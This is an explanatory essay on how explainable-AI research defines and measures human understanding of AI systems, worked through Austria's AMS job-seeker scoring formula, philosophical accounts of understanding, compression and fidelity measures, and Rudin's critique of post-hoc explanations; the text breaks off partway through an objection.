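# What it means to understand an AI system, and how that understanding is measured

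## Why treat understanding an AI system as something a person learns?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build, use, oversee or are affected by them. It draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Its first systems, in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoned from hand-written rules and could describe their steps in words. Most current work concerns machine learning, where a program fits its internal numbers to past examples and nobody writes the rules.

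A system can be opaque for more than one reason. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites four complaints listed by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Sometimes the owner keeps the algorithm secret, to protect a trade secret or for security. Sometimes experts know the algorithm well, but it is too complex for a layperson to follow. People may also understand how an algorithm works and still find its decisions unreasonable, or want to know how those decisions fit with the law or morality. Disclosing the algorithm ends the secrecy but does little to make a complex algorithm easier to follow, and describing how it works doesn't give people the justification they want for its decisions.

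In this field, an explanation is information that someone gives a person about how an AI system works or why it produced an output. Researchers sort explanations by scope. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a local explanation covers the relation between a specific input and its output, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the model as a whole. A local explanation answers "What did it just do?" and a global one answers "How does it work?" A good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered.

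### The Austrian employability score

One real system serves as the example throughout. The Austrian public employment service, AMS, wanted to estimate each job-seeker's chance of finding work and distribute its support accordingly. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, AMS began developing the concept in 2016 and planned to require counsellors to use the system from January 2021. Its official name was AMAS, for labour market opportunities assistance system, but most people call it the AMS algorithm.

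It suits the purpose because so little of it is hidden. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the method, including a sample formula with its numbers. The formula uses nine characteristics: gender, age group, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care obligations (for women only), occupational group, previous career, and the type of local labour market. The model is a logistic regression. Each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed weight, the weights and a constant sum to a number *z*, and a standard curve turns *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

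$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The short-term score is the estimated probability that a person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The long-term score is the probability of at least 180 days of work within 24 months. A short-term score above 66% puts a person in the "high" group, a long-term score below 25% puts them in the "low" group, and everyone else is "medium".

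The published short-term weights can be applied to an invented job-seeker, Eva. She is 38, an Austrian citizen with a completed apprenticeship and a child to look after, and she works in services in a type 3 district, on a scale of five types. She worked at least 1,028 days in the last four years. In that time she registered with AMS once, for less than six months, and took part in no AMS programme.

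| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Care obligations | −0.15 |
| District of type 3 | −0.18 |
| Earlier AMS case in one of the last four years | +0.65 |
| Sum (*z*) | 0.43 |

Her other characteristics match the reference group (young Austrian men in service jobs, with compulsory schooling only), so they add nothing. With *z* = 0.43, the curve gives Eva a short-term score of 61%, which is too low for the "high" group. Holl and colleagues print weights for the short-term score only, so nobody can finish the classification by hand. But a person with a 61% chance of 90 days' work in seven months is very unlikely to fall below 25% on the easier long-term test, so Eva is almost certainly "medium".

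If Eva were a man and nothing else changed, the weights for gender and care obligations would both drop out, because the formula has no care term for fathers. The sum would rise to 0.72 and the score to 67%, which is above the cutoff. Holl and colleagues report that, across the roughly 440,000 cases with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women scored in the "high" range at the start of their case.

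It isn't obvious whether this harms Eva. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of how people come to understand this system, describes what each group would have received. People in the "high" group would get fewer support measures, since AMS expected them to find work anyway, and people in the "medium" group would get the regular range. AMS would refer people in the "low" group to another facility. Teenagers, people with disabilities and people over 50 would get extra support whatever their score. So a person whose score put them in the "medium" group instead of the "high" group would get more help. Being put in the "low" group instead of the "medium" group could leave them worse off, because "low" clients kept access to most measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to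 PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

In its training slides, AMS (2020) told counsellors that the score was a "second opinion" and that the decision was theirs, except when an agency rule fixed the group (for young people, for example, or people with a job already promised) or a separate check gave a different result. A counsellor who changed a score had to give a reason.

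The system's legality depended on that power to overrule. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it, partly on the ground that it amounted to prohibited automated decision-making under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. After five years of appeals, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system does not breach the GDPR, because counsellors kept full authority to decide. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. AMS never put the system into regular nationwide use. It deleted the data and everything built on it in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported.

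### From explanation to understanding to purpose

The court's reasoning relied on counsellors being able to judge a score for themselves. AMS trained them and gave them explanations of why a client had been placed in a group. Such measures rest on the same hope as most of XAI, and two groups of researchers have set out that hope as a chain of steps.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a hypothesis about how users learn to understand a system. Users first form a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, from instruction. They then refine it through experience with the system, including the explanations it supplies. A good mental model, under this hypothesis, leads to better performance and appropriate trust. The paper proposes testing the hypothesis with a separate kind of measure for each step.

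Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, treat performance and trust as only two of the things people want from understanding a system. They call these goals desiderata and list 29 from a review of more than 100 publications, including fairness, accountability, safety and informed consent. In their model, a method supplies explanatory information, a person engages with it and understands the system better, and that understanding affects how far the desideratum is satisfied. Context influences the last two steps. If the desideratum remains unsatisfied, the designers go back and change the explanation.

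They also distinguish two ways a desideratum can be satisfied. It is substantially satisfied when the system has the desired property, for example when the AMS score is fair. It is epistemically satisfied when people are in a position to know whether the system has that property. Understanding mostly serves epistemic satisfaction. If Eva's counsellor understood the formula completely, the formula would be no more or less fair, but the counsellor might be able to tell whether it is fair.

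In 2021, the evidence for this chain was thin. Langer and colleagues found that most of the publications in their review only asserted that XAI helps with a given desideratum, and that a minority tested it. Many studies examine how explanations affect understanding, the middle link in the chain, but Schmude and colleagues observed in 2023 that what constitutes understanding "is not always discussed". Without a definition, a researcher can measure whatever is easy to collect. Hoffman and colleagues, for instance, offer a questionnaire on "explanation satisfaction", which they define as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. They measure mental models separately, so a study that used only the questionnaire would measure users' feeling of understanding but not their mental models.

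Measuring what people understand, as well as how well they decide, helps to show why explanations fail. Suppose counsellors accept bad scores even though an explanation sits next to each one. The explanation may have been wrong, they may have misread it, or they may have understood it but had only eight minutes per client. Each fault needs a different repair, and decision quality alone can't distinguish between them. Langer and colleagues make essentially this argument for defining every step and measuring it separately. For a single tool in a single office, it may be enough to know that counsellors make better decisions with explanations than without.

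### Being told and having learned

Teachers have long faced the same gap between what they present and what their students learn, and they deal with it by stating learning outcomes. A learning outcome is something a person should be able to do after instruction that they could not do before. For example, "the score uses nine characteristics" is content, while "a job-seeker can say which change in her record would move her into another group" is a learning outcome that someone can check.

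The AMS system shows that a complete account of a system can teach people very little. Holl and colleagues point out that because every characteristic has only a few categories, the whole model fits in a table of 81,000 rows, one for each possible combination, with the score beside it. If AMS had published that table, it would have been a complete and exact account of the formula's outputs, but hardly anyone would have learned anything from it. Eva, for example, could have looked up her score of 61% but not the reason for it.

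Even the short list of weights is easy to misread. A person can pass a quiz on which characteristics it includes and still get the direction of an effect wrong. In the published formula, repeated unemployment raises the score, as long as the spells were short and everything else stays equal. Most people who hear that "previous career" counts would guess the opposite. A young man in the reference group scores 52%, while the same man with AMS cases in three of the last four years scores 89%. One plausible reason is that some people with repeated cases are seasonal workers whom the same employer takes back every spring.

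This makes it harder to hold that some models are understandable in themselves. Mueller and colleagues cite logistic regression as a simple model that decision makers can understand, in contrast to deep neural networks. The comparison is surely right, but it applies to people who have already learned what a weight and a probability curve are. Hoffman and colleagues go further and treat explanation as an interaction rather than a property of statements. In their view, it depends on what the learner needs, already knows and is trying to do.

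If understanding belongs to a person, nobody can certify a system as "understandable" without saying to whom, after what instruction, and for what purpose. A regulator may find that inconvenient. But the requirement fits the people involved, because a developer looking for an error, a counsellor meeting with a client, and Eva herself have different things to learn about the same formula.

What, then, would each of them have learned? The most useful starting point is a definition from Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, a study of how people without technical training discuss the AMS system alone and in groups. They hold that transparency does not equal understanding, and they assemble an account of understanding from philosophy, education and cognitive science. It has four parts:

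1. Understanding is connecting and applying information. This comes from the philosophers Christoph Baumberger, Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun, and from Stephen Grimm. Eva's counsellor would relate the weights to one another and use them on the next client.
2. Understanding is an attempt to grasp the underlying structure of something by simplifying it. The source is the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Few people could hold 81,000 rows in mind, but "short spells out of work help, long ones hurt" is manageable.
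3. Understanding has several facets, emotional as well as analytical: to explain, interpret, apply, take perspective, empathise and self-reflect. The educators Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe drew up this list for teachers.
4. Understanding is a "working" mental model, which a person builds by noticing gaps and filling them until they judge it sufficient. This is from the psychologist Frank Keil.

All four describe something a person does or has, rather than a quality of the explanation, which is the main reason to treat them as accounts of learning. Schmude and colleagues join them with an "and", but they don't fit together quite that smoothly. Keil's part leaves the learner to decide when the model is good enough. Yet Wiggins and McTighe, the source of the facets, list not knowing that one does not understand as one of three barriers to understanding, along with forgetting and being unable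 to use what one has learned. A counsellor with the wrong idea about repeated unemployment will think the idea is complete until it gets a client's score wrong.

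## Is understanding a matter of connecting and applying information?

The first definition on Schmude and colleagues' list depends on a difference between understanding and knowledge. Knowledge can come in separate pieces. A person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. The things people understand are more interconnected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). People understand even a spilled cup of coffee by connecting the spill with the knee that jostled the table. So a counsellor could know every weight in the AMS formula and still not understand the formula.

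### What grasping adds to knowing

Philosophers usually call the missing element "grasping". Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that to understand a subject is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". "Grasp" is a metaphor, and Kvanvig never develops it much further, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Nobody can write a test for grasping without a more literal definition.

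Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, tries to explain grasping something as the ability to work out how a change in one part of it would affect, or fail to affect, the other parts. Suppose a reliable witness tells a man that the coffee spilled because a woman's knee hit the table. He now knows the cause, but he may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled without a knock. On this account, someone who understands the spill can answer such questions.

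The account also explains how understanding grows. In an example from Grimm's *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue* (2017), a child sees a helium balloon rise for the first time. She gains some understanding by ruling out its colour and the time of day as causes and concluding that the gas makes it rise. Once she learns that helium is lighter than air, she can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, she can infer that any other gas lighter than air would also lift the balloon.

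*What Is Understanding?* (Baumberger, Beisbart and Brun, 2017) distinguishes explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is the case, from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject matter. A counsellor who understands why Eva scored 61% has explanatory understanding, while one who understands the formula as a whole has objectual understanding. This distinction roughly matches the one between local and global explanations.

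Some philosophers doubt that grasping is anything more than knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but thinks they are quite ordinary, and he holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. This dispute probably matters less for measurement than it seems to, because both sides can expect a person who understands to answer what-if questions. They differ over whether that takes a special ability or just enough of the right knowledge.

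If grasping is an ability, an explanation alone can't pass it on, just as a teacher can't give someone the ability to swim just by talking. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat held that telling people things passes on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. Grimm replies that it sometimes does. Someone who asks why a colleague is late and hears "traffic" understands at once, because they already have the background ideas. "Care obligations: −0.15" might work the same way for a statistician, but it won't for most job-seekers.

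### Two counsellors with the same facts

Two invented counsellors, Jonas and Petra, have both memorised the published weights, the rule for adding them up and the 66% cutoff for the "high" group. Their two clients, Eva and Maria, have the same record, except that Maria has no child to look after and lives in a district of the baseline type, which carries no deduction. The formula puts Maria in the "high" group and Eva below it.

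| Case | Sum (*z*) | Short-term score | Above 66%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.43 | 61% | No |
| Eva without care obligations | 0.58 | 64% | No |
| Eva in a baseline district | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| Maria (both differences) | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |

When asked why the two women are in different groups, Jonas correctly says that care obligations and Eva's district both lower the score. But when Eva asks whether she would be "high" if she had no child to look after, he wrongly says yes.

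Petra has connected the same facts. A score of 66% corresponds to a sum of about 0.66, so Eva's sum is 0.23 short. Her care obligations lower it by 0.15 and her district lowers it by 0.18, so it takes both to account for the gap. Petra can also apply these facts to a client she has never met. A man with Eva's record already scores 67%, so moving to a baseline district would raise his score to 71% without changing his group.

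Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives a compact notation for the difference. Read $t:\varphi$ as "*t* explains why $\varphi$ is the case" and $K_i$ as "person *i* knows that":

$$\text{knowing why: } \exists t\, K_i(t:\varphi) \qquad\quad \text{understanding why: } \exists t_1 \exists t_2\, K_i(t_2:(t_1:\varphi))$$

Knowing why something is true requires an explanation, and understanding why also requires a second explanation, of why the first one explains anything. Jonas has the first explanation, $t_1$, which is the two differences between the women. Petra also has the second, $t_2$, which is that the two deductions together exceed the distance to the cutoff. Wei then extends this single step into a series of levels, because understanding comes in degrees and knowledge, on the usual view, does not. For example, a child and an astrophysicist can both understand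 why the Earth orbits the Sun, but the astrophysicist understands it better. The logic can express that comparison, but it does not specify what makes one standard of explanation higher than another.

A third colleague poses a problem for Grimm's account. He keeps the full table of 81,000 possible job-seekers on his desk and answers every one of Eva's questions correctly by looking up the row. If understanding were only the ability to answer what-if questions, he would understand as well as Petra does as long as he had his table. The philosopher Christoph Kelp, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, argues that understanding can't require doing anything with what one knows. He imagines an all-knowing being who never draws an inference or makes a prediction, because it already knows every answer, and argues that it surely understands everything. Philosophers who tie understanding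 to an ability can deny that such a being understands.

The colleague with the table is an easier case, because his table covers only a limited set of cases. If AMS halved the deduction for care obligations, Petra could work out that Eva would rise to 62% and stay below the cutoff, while the colleague would have to wait for a new table. So a test has to include questions about cases that a learner could not have stored.

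### People have reasons and formulas do not

Grimm's account suits a formula well because its parts depend on one another. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it also suits people. Giambattista Vico, Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood all held that understanding human beings also requires reconstructing their point of view from the inside. This requirement doesn't apply to a helium balloon, which has no point of view. Grimm illustrates the idea with the classicist Mary Beard, who walks through the ruins of Ephesus, once a centre of the Roman slave trade. Beard says that to understand what went on there, and not just deplore it, we have to get into the mindset of the buyers. She guesses that they thought they were doing their shopping.

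Grimm has also argued that the gap is narrower than this tradition supposes. In *Why Study History?* (2016), he points out that actions depend on reasons. Alexander the Great's decision to invade India in 326 BC depended on his desire to reach the ends of the world and his belief that the invasion would get him there. A historian who works this out has grasped a structure, much as the child with the balloon has. But Grimm thinks understanding people also involves something else, which Morales labels "understanding-as-taking-to-be-good" and criticises in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*. Other critics of the older tradition worry that people who try to enter another mind will find their own concerns there.

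Like the balloon, the AMS formula has no motives. Its −0.15 for care obligations comes from past cases. But people decided to apply the care term only to women, and understanding that decision requires asking what they were trying to do. A learner who confuses how the number was calculated with why people made that decision will look for a motive in the arithmetic, or treat a human choice as a fact of nature.

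### Where teachers put understanding

In 1956 a committee of educators under Benjamin Bloom separated knowledge from understanding in a taxonomy of teaching goals. Its six levels were knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A 2001 revision turned the levels into verbs and swapped the top two, giving remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. "Understand", the second level, covers tasks such as interpreting, giving examples and summarising. A counsellor who can summarise how the AMS score works has reached this level, even if she has never used the summary with a client.

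The education researcher David Perkins uses a stricter criterion. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl et al., 2023) quotes his view that people show understanding when they can "think and act flexibly around what they know". A learner who can't go beyond routine doesn't understand. On this view, understanding is close to transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a case that nobody taught. Jonas would not meet Perkins's criterion, although he would pass at Bloom's second level.

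The definition in Schmude and colleagues' list covers both connecting and applying information. Connecting information falls partly under "understand" and partly under "analyse", while applying it is a separate level between them. The distinction matters for measurement because one experimenter may ask participants to summarise an explanation, another may give them an unfamiliar client, and both will report that they measured understanding. Perkins's standard fits the counsellors better because each client is a new case. However, a person can fail on a new case for reasons that have little to do with understanding, such as weak arithmetic.

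The levels also don't have to come in order. Critics have long questioned the taxonomy's hierarchy, and some teachers deliberately start with application and introduce the concepts afterwards. A counsellor might well learn more from seeing twenty clients and then attending a lecture than from doing the same things in the reverse order.

### Knowledge that a person recites but does not use

In 1929 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained of "inert" ideas, and psychologists now use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that a person can state but does not apply. Buschmeier and colleagues give the example of someone who knows all about spinning wheels, fibres and twist but does not know how fast to draw out the fibre or when to stop the wheel.

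They also collect several explanations from earlier research by Alexander Renkl and colleagues, each of which could apply to the counsellor at the AMS. She may be able to use what she knows but see no benefit in doing so, perhaps because she has to justify every score she changes. She may not recognise when her knowledge applies. She knows that the formula ignores fathers' care obligations, but when a single father sits down in front of her, she may not realise that this is the case her trainer described. Or she may have had too little practice for applying her knowledge to become routine. Better explanations on the screen might help her recognise such cases, but they would do little to convince her that using her knowledge is worthwhile, and developing a routine takes time.

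Other researchers think nothing has gone wrong. According to theories of "situated" cognition, people always learn in a particular setting, and what they learn in a training room is naturally tied to that setting. If that is right, we can learn little about a counsellor's work at the desk from her quiz score, however carefully someone wrote the quiz.

### Comprehension and being able to act

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", which a person can put into words, and enabledness, or "knowing how", which is the ability to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep, which gives four fields. Their main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by counting down in a loop. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, while one with deep comprehension sees how the countdown eventually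 stops the loop and notices that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness.

Applied to counsellors at the AMS, the four fields might look like this:

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow comprehension** | Knows that the score uses nine characteristics and can read a client's group off the screen | Has a good nose for doubtful scores after years of cases, but can't say what is wrong with them |
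| **Deep comprehension** | Can explain how the weights combine, but gets stuck when a client asks what would change her group | Can explain the score, answer the client and justify overruling it |

Buschmeier and colleagues link the bottom right field to "agency", the capacity to control a situation and adapt it to one's own goals. They treat depth as a matter of degree, so the fields have no sharp boundaries, and what counts as deep depends on the goal. They also doubt that the top right field has extreme cases beyond skills such as speaking one's native language, because choosing the right action in a new situation takes some comprehension.

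Learners move between the fields through what the model's designers call bootstrapping, in which progress in either comprehension or action advances the other. The designers sketch three routes. In the first, a person practises a skill until it becomes automatic, and comprehension may then decline because the steps have merged into a routine that is hard to put into words. In the second, a person with outside help, such as a colleague or a chatbot, can do more and more, up to a limit, while comprehension stays the same. In the third, a person acts first, and comprehension grows in steps as further explanations arrive.

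In their example from XAI, a system has rejected a bank customer's loan application. The customer knows how to read the system's explanations but knows nothing about lending. She asks how the decision would differ with another income, amount or term, and finds that small changes to several inputs may affect it more than a large change to one. After enough questions, she can predict decisions herself. Eva could learn the AMS formula in the same way. She would try the district and the care obligations separately, find that neither is enough, then try them together and reach Petra's conclusion without seeing the weights. But the example assumes that the customer already knows how to ask such questions and interpret the answers, and Buschmeier and colleagues point out that conventional XAI leaves both tasks entirely to the user.

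The model is a proposal, and its inventors present no experiment that tests it. Comprehension is also hard to measure separately from enabledness, as they partly concede, because a person shows it only by doing something, such as answering a question or sorting a case, which is also a sign of enabledness. They suggest pairing a task with a questionnaire, so that someone who does the task but can't explain it counts as having shallower comprehension. This is workable, but it may underrate people who are bad at explaining themselves. Buschmeier and colleagues also don't separate understanding from knowledge, and call the differences marginal at best. Yet they describe deep comprehension as consisting of highly interconnected concepts, which is close to what Kvanvig and Grimm mean by understanding.

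### Must the connections be true?

Karl, another invented counsellor, thinks the AMS score rewards stability. In his view, an apprenticeship raises the score because trained workers stay in their jobs, care obligations lower it because they interrupt work, and every earlier registration with AMS lowers it too. His beliefs support one another, and he applies them all day. He tells Eva that her earlier registration lowers her score, when it actually raises it from 45% to 61%.

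Most people would say that Karl doesn't understand the score, even though he connects information and applies it, and so meets the definition as worded. Philosophers disagree about how much truth understanding requires, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers by strictness.

The most lenient view, associated with Linda Zagzebski, is that a person can understand a subject without any true beliefs about it, as long as their beliefs are coherent. On this view, Karl would count as understanding, and so would anyone with a sufficiently coherent delusion. Two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand the same subject equally well. The view also conflicts with how people talk. A student who gets a bad grade says "I thought I understood this", taking back the earlier claim to understand. The strictest view requires every belief to be true, so an expert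 who made one trivial mistake would not count as understanding the subject.

Kvanvig takes a middle position, on which the central beliefs must be true but peripheral mistakes only make the understanding poorer. Catherine Elgin objects that even central beliefs can be false. She argues that a seven-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and that Copernicus advanced the understanding of the planets although he thought their orbits were circles. Duncan Pritchard replies that people can work with a useful falsehood without believing it. His reply is convincing for a physicist who knows that an equation is an idealisation, but less so for the child, who presumably believes what she says.

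Another option is to give Karl's state a different name. Wayne Riggs calls it "intelligibility" and Grimm calls it "subjective understanding", a sense of how ideas fit together, whether or not they are true. A separate name seems right for XAI, because the purpose there is to let someone catch bad scores, and Karl would flag the wrong ones.

Kvanvig's position still needs a way to tell central beliefs from peripheral ones, and the AMS case suggests that no general list of central beliefs would work. Karl's mistake about earlier registrations makes his account of Eva badly wrong, but it doesn't affect his account of a client who has never registered before. Which beliefs are central depends on the questions a person has to answer, and a tester can fix those questions by choosing the clients in advance. Karl will then get some clients right and others badly wrong, and this graded result is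 more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on whether he understands.

It also matters what the beliefs are true of. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the thing a person understands from the representation through which they understand it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a map of Manhattan. Petra's beliefs are true of the formula. If she uses the formula as her map of the Austrian labour market, her understanding of the market can be no better than that map. She is right that moving to a baseline district would raise Eva's score by about four points, but she could understand the formula perfectly and still be wrong about whether moving would help Eva find a job.

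## Can a simplified account give real understanding of a complex model?

Linda Zagzebski's definition of understanding, the second on Schmude and colleagues' list, is that people grasp the structure of something by simplifying it, much as a map is useful partly because of what it leaves out. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), Zagzebski holds that people understand structures, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a web of causes. People represent these structures in a form other than sentences, such as a diagram.

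Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes a remark that understanding involves grasping how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps to the whole. Páez's own example is a subway map, which gets the distances between stations and the exact course of the tunnels wrong but has to get the lines, stations and intersections right to be useful. A simplified account of an AI system will also be wrong about some things. It is hard to say which errors it can contain and still give people an understanding of the system.

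### Understanding and compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld goes further and equates understanding with compression, as when a computer shrinks a file. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) summarise his account in *Why We Care About Understanding*, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a compact representation of it from which she can generate useful information. Petra, the counsellor who had connected the AMS weights, fits this description well, because she can work out any client's score from a short list of numbers, while her colleague needs the table's 81,000 rows.

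Queloz and Beckmann think this is nearly right. Johannes Kepler used patterns in the planets' motion to compress two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws, and astronomers understood the planets better as a result. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it out in shorthand, but that would have used patterns in the notation and taught the stenographer nothing about the planets. Similarly, a zip file of the AMS table would be much smaller, but nobody could use it to work out what would happen if AMS changed a weight.

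So they treat compression as something that understanding makes possible. In their definition, a cognitive system, such as a person, understands a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that helps it predict and compress data in that domain. "Structure-sensitive" means that the model preserves how things in the domain depend on one another. Understanding is deeper when the model is shorter, more accurate, or applicable to more cases.

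They also have a theory about why people want such short models. Limited memory alone would not lead anyone to three laws on a single page. People also need to show others that they know what they are talking about and to teach what they know, and a few general principles make both easier. Neither need constrains a machine-learning system that engineers train only to predict accurately. Such a system can predict well with a model too complex for anyone to communicate, which Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding". Much of XAI is an attempt to communicate such a model anyway.

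The formal version of their account measures descriptions in bits, or zeros and ones. $L(D)$ is the length of the data written out in full. $L(M)$ is the length of the model. $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever someone still has to write down after stating the model, such as a list of exceptions. The model compresses the data if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

A model that predicts well makes $L(D \mid M)$ small, because we don't have to record what the model already predicts. When a model gives probabilities, recording an outcome with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so less likely outcomes take more bits. The AMS formula gives Eva a 61% chance of finding work. Recording the outcome takes 0.7 bits if she finds work and 1.4 bits if she doesn't. $L(D \mid M)$ is the total number of bits for all the cases.

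Someone who is forming a mental model then faces a trade-off:

$$\min_M \; L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

The first term favours models that predict new cases well, and the second favours short models. The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much brevity matters. A counsellor with eight minutes per client has reason to set it high, while an auditor who has to find every bad score has reason to set it low. People can only fit their models to past cases, so they risk learning coincidences, and a preference for short models reduces that risk.

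### A short rule for 48 job-seekers

The AMS formula is simple enough to try this out by hand. Take 48 invented job-seekers who match Eva in citizenship, health, occupation and days worked, and who differ in five ways:

- aged under 30, or 30 to 49
- a man, a woman, or a woman with care obligations
- living in a baseline district or a type 3 district
- with or without a completed apprenticeship
- with or without an AMS case in one of the last four years

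The published weights put nine of the 48 in the "high" group. Jonas, who never learned to connect the weights, decides to remember a single rule instead: people with both an apprenticeship and an earlier AMS case are "high", and everyone else is not. His rule puts 12 people in the "high" group. These are their actual short-term scores:

| | Under 30, baseline district | Under 30, type 3 | 30 to 49, baseline district | 30 to 49, type 3 |
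|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 74% | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| Woman | 71% | 67% | 68% | 64% |
| Woman with care obligations | 68% | 64% | 65% | 61% (Eva) |

Eight of the 12 score above the 66% cutoff and four score below it. The rule also misses one person, a man under 30 in a baseline district who has an earlier case but no apprenticeship and scores 68%. That makes five errors in 48 cases. Researchers use the word fidelity for how closely an explanation or simplified model matches the system it describes. Jonas's rule matches in 43 of the 48 cases, so its fidelity is 90%.

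A plain list of who is "high" takes one bit per person, or 48 bits. For the rule, five bits can mark which of the five characteristics it uses, and two more can give the required values, so $L(M)$ is 7. The exceptions take three bits for their number and six bits each for their position in the list, so $L(D \mid M)$ is 33. The total is 40 bits, which is less than 48, so the rule compresses the data.

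Compression is a stricter test here than fidelity. The rule "nobody is high" agrees with the formula in 39 of 48 cases (81%), but stating the rule and its nine exceptions takes 63 bits, which is more than describing the cases without a rule.

The exact formula makes no errors, but in this small example it needs seven weights (counting the constant) and a cutoff. At ten bits each, that is 80 bits, more than the list itself. The formula beats Jonas's rule only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.45. A more exact model is worth its length when it covers more cases. For the full table of 81,000 possible job-seekers, even a formula with 30 numbers would take only 300 bits, compared with 81,000 for the table.

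Writing down the rule in a different code would change these figures. Nobody can measure the length of a model in a counsellor's head, so the theory is better for comparing explanations than for grading people.

The total also doesn't show whom the errors affect. All four people whom Jonas wrongly puts in the "high" group are women, and three of them have care obligations. This pattern arises because his rule leaves out gender and care obligations, which is what makes it short.

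Suppose another counsellor believes that only men with an apprenticeship and an earlier case are "high". This rule wrongly excludes four women and the same young man, so it also makes five errors and has a fidelity of 90%. A fidelity score therefore can't distinguish the two rules, even though one counsellor would tell Eva that gender has nothing to do with her group and the other would tell her that it decides everything.

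### Rudin's objection

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. People usually have to build a simplified account of such a model separately. This post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation typically comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment.

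Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simplified explanations of a black box model "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a person who can't tell which 10% are wrong can't trust any of them.

A second argument concerns explanations that predict well for the wrong reasons, as the two rules about gender do. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that many American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model of COMPAS that included race, found that race mattered in the model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Since age and criminal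 history are correlated with race in the data, a linear model of COMPAS can give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations.

This simplification misled people about the question they cared about most. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a score can disadvantage a group through characteristics correlated with membership in it. But that problem would need a different remedy from a system that takes race as an input.

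An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification. Rudin shows two such maps for one picture of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the first map may think they understand why the system recognised a husky, when they have learned only which parts of the image influenced it.

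Rudin advises using a model that people can follow in the first place. She finds that complicated models often have little or no advantage when the data consists of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and criminal record. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

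AMS had already followed this advice by choosing logistic regression, but Jonas still ended up with a rule that is wrong about Eva. People who use an interpretable model avoid the errors of a second model built to explain it, but they will still simplify it in their heads. However, they can check their simplification against the original, which judges who use COMPAS cannot do.

### The reply from idealised science

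Philosophers have turned Rudin's worry into what some of them call the rationalisation objection. A person who is asked to justify a choice may make up a plausible reason afterwards, and post-hoc explanations could be doing the same for machines. The objection runs as follows:

1. The explanation comes from a model that does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. That model sometimes makes different predictions from the black box.
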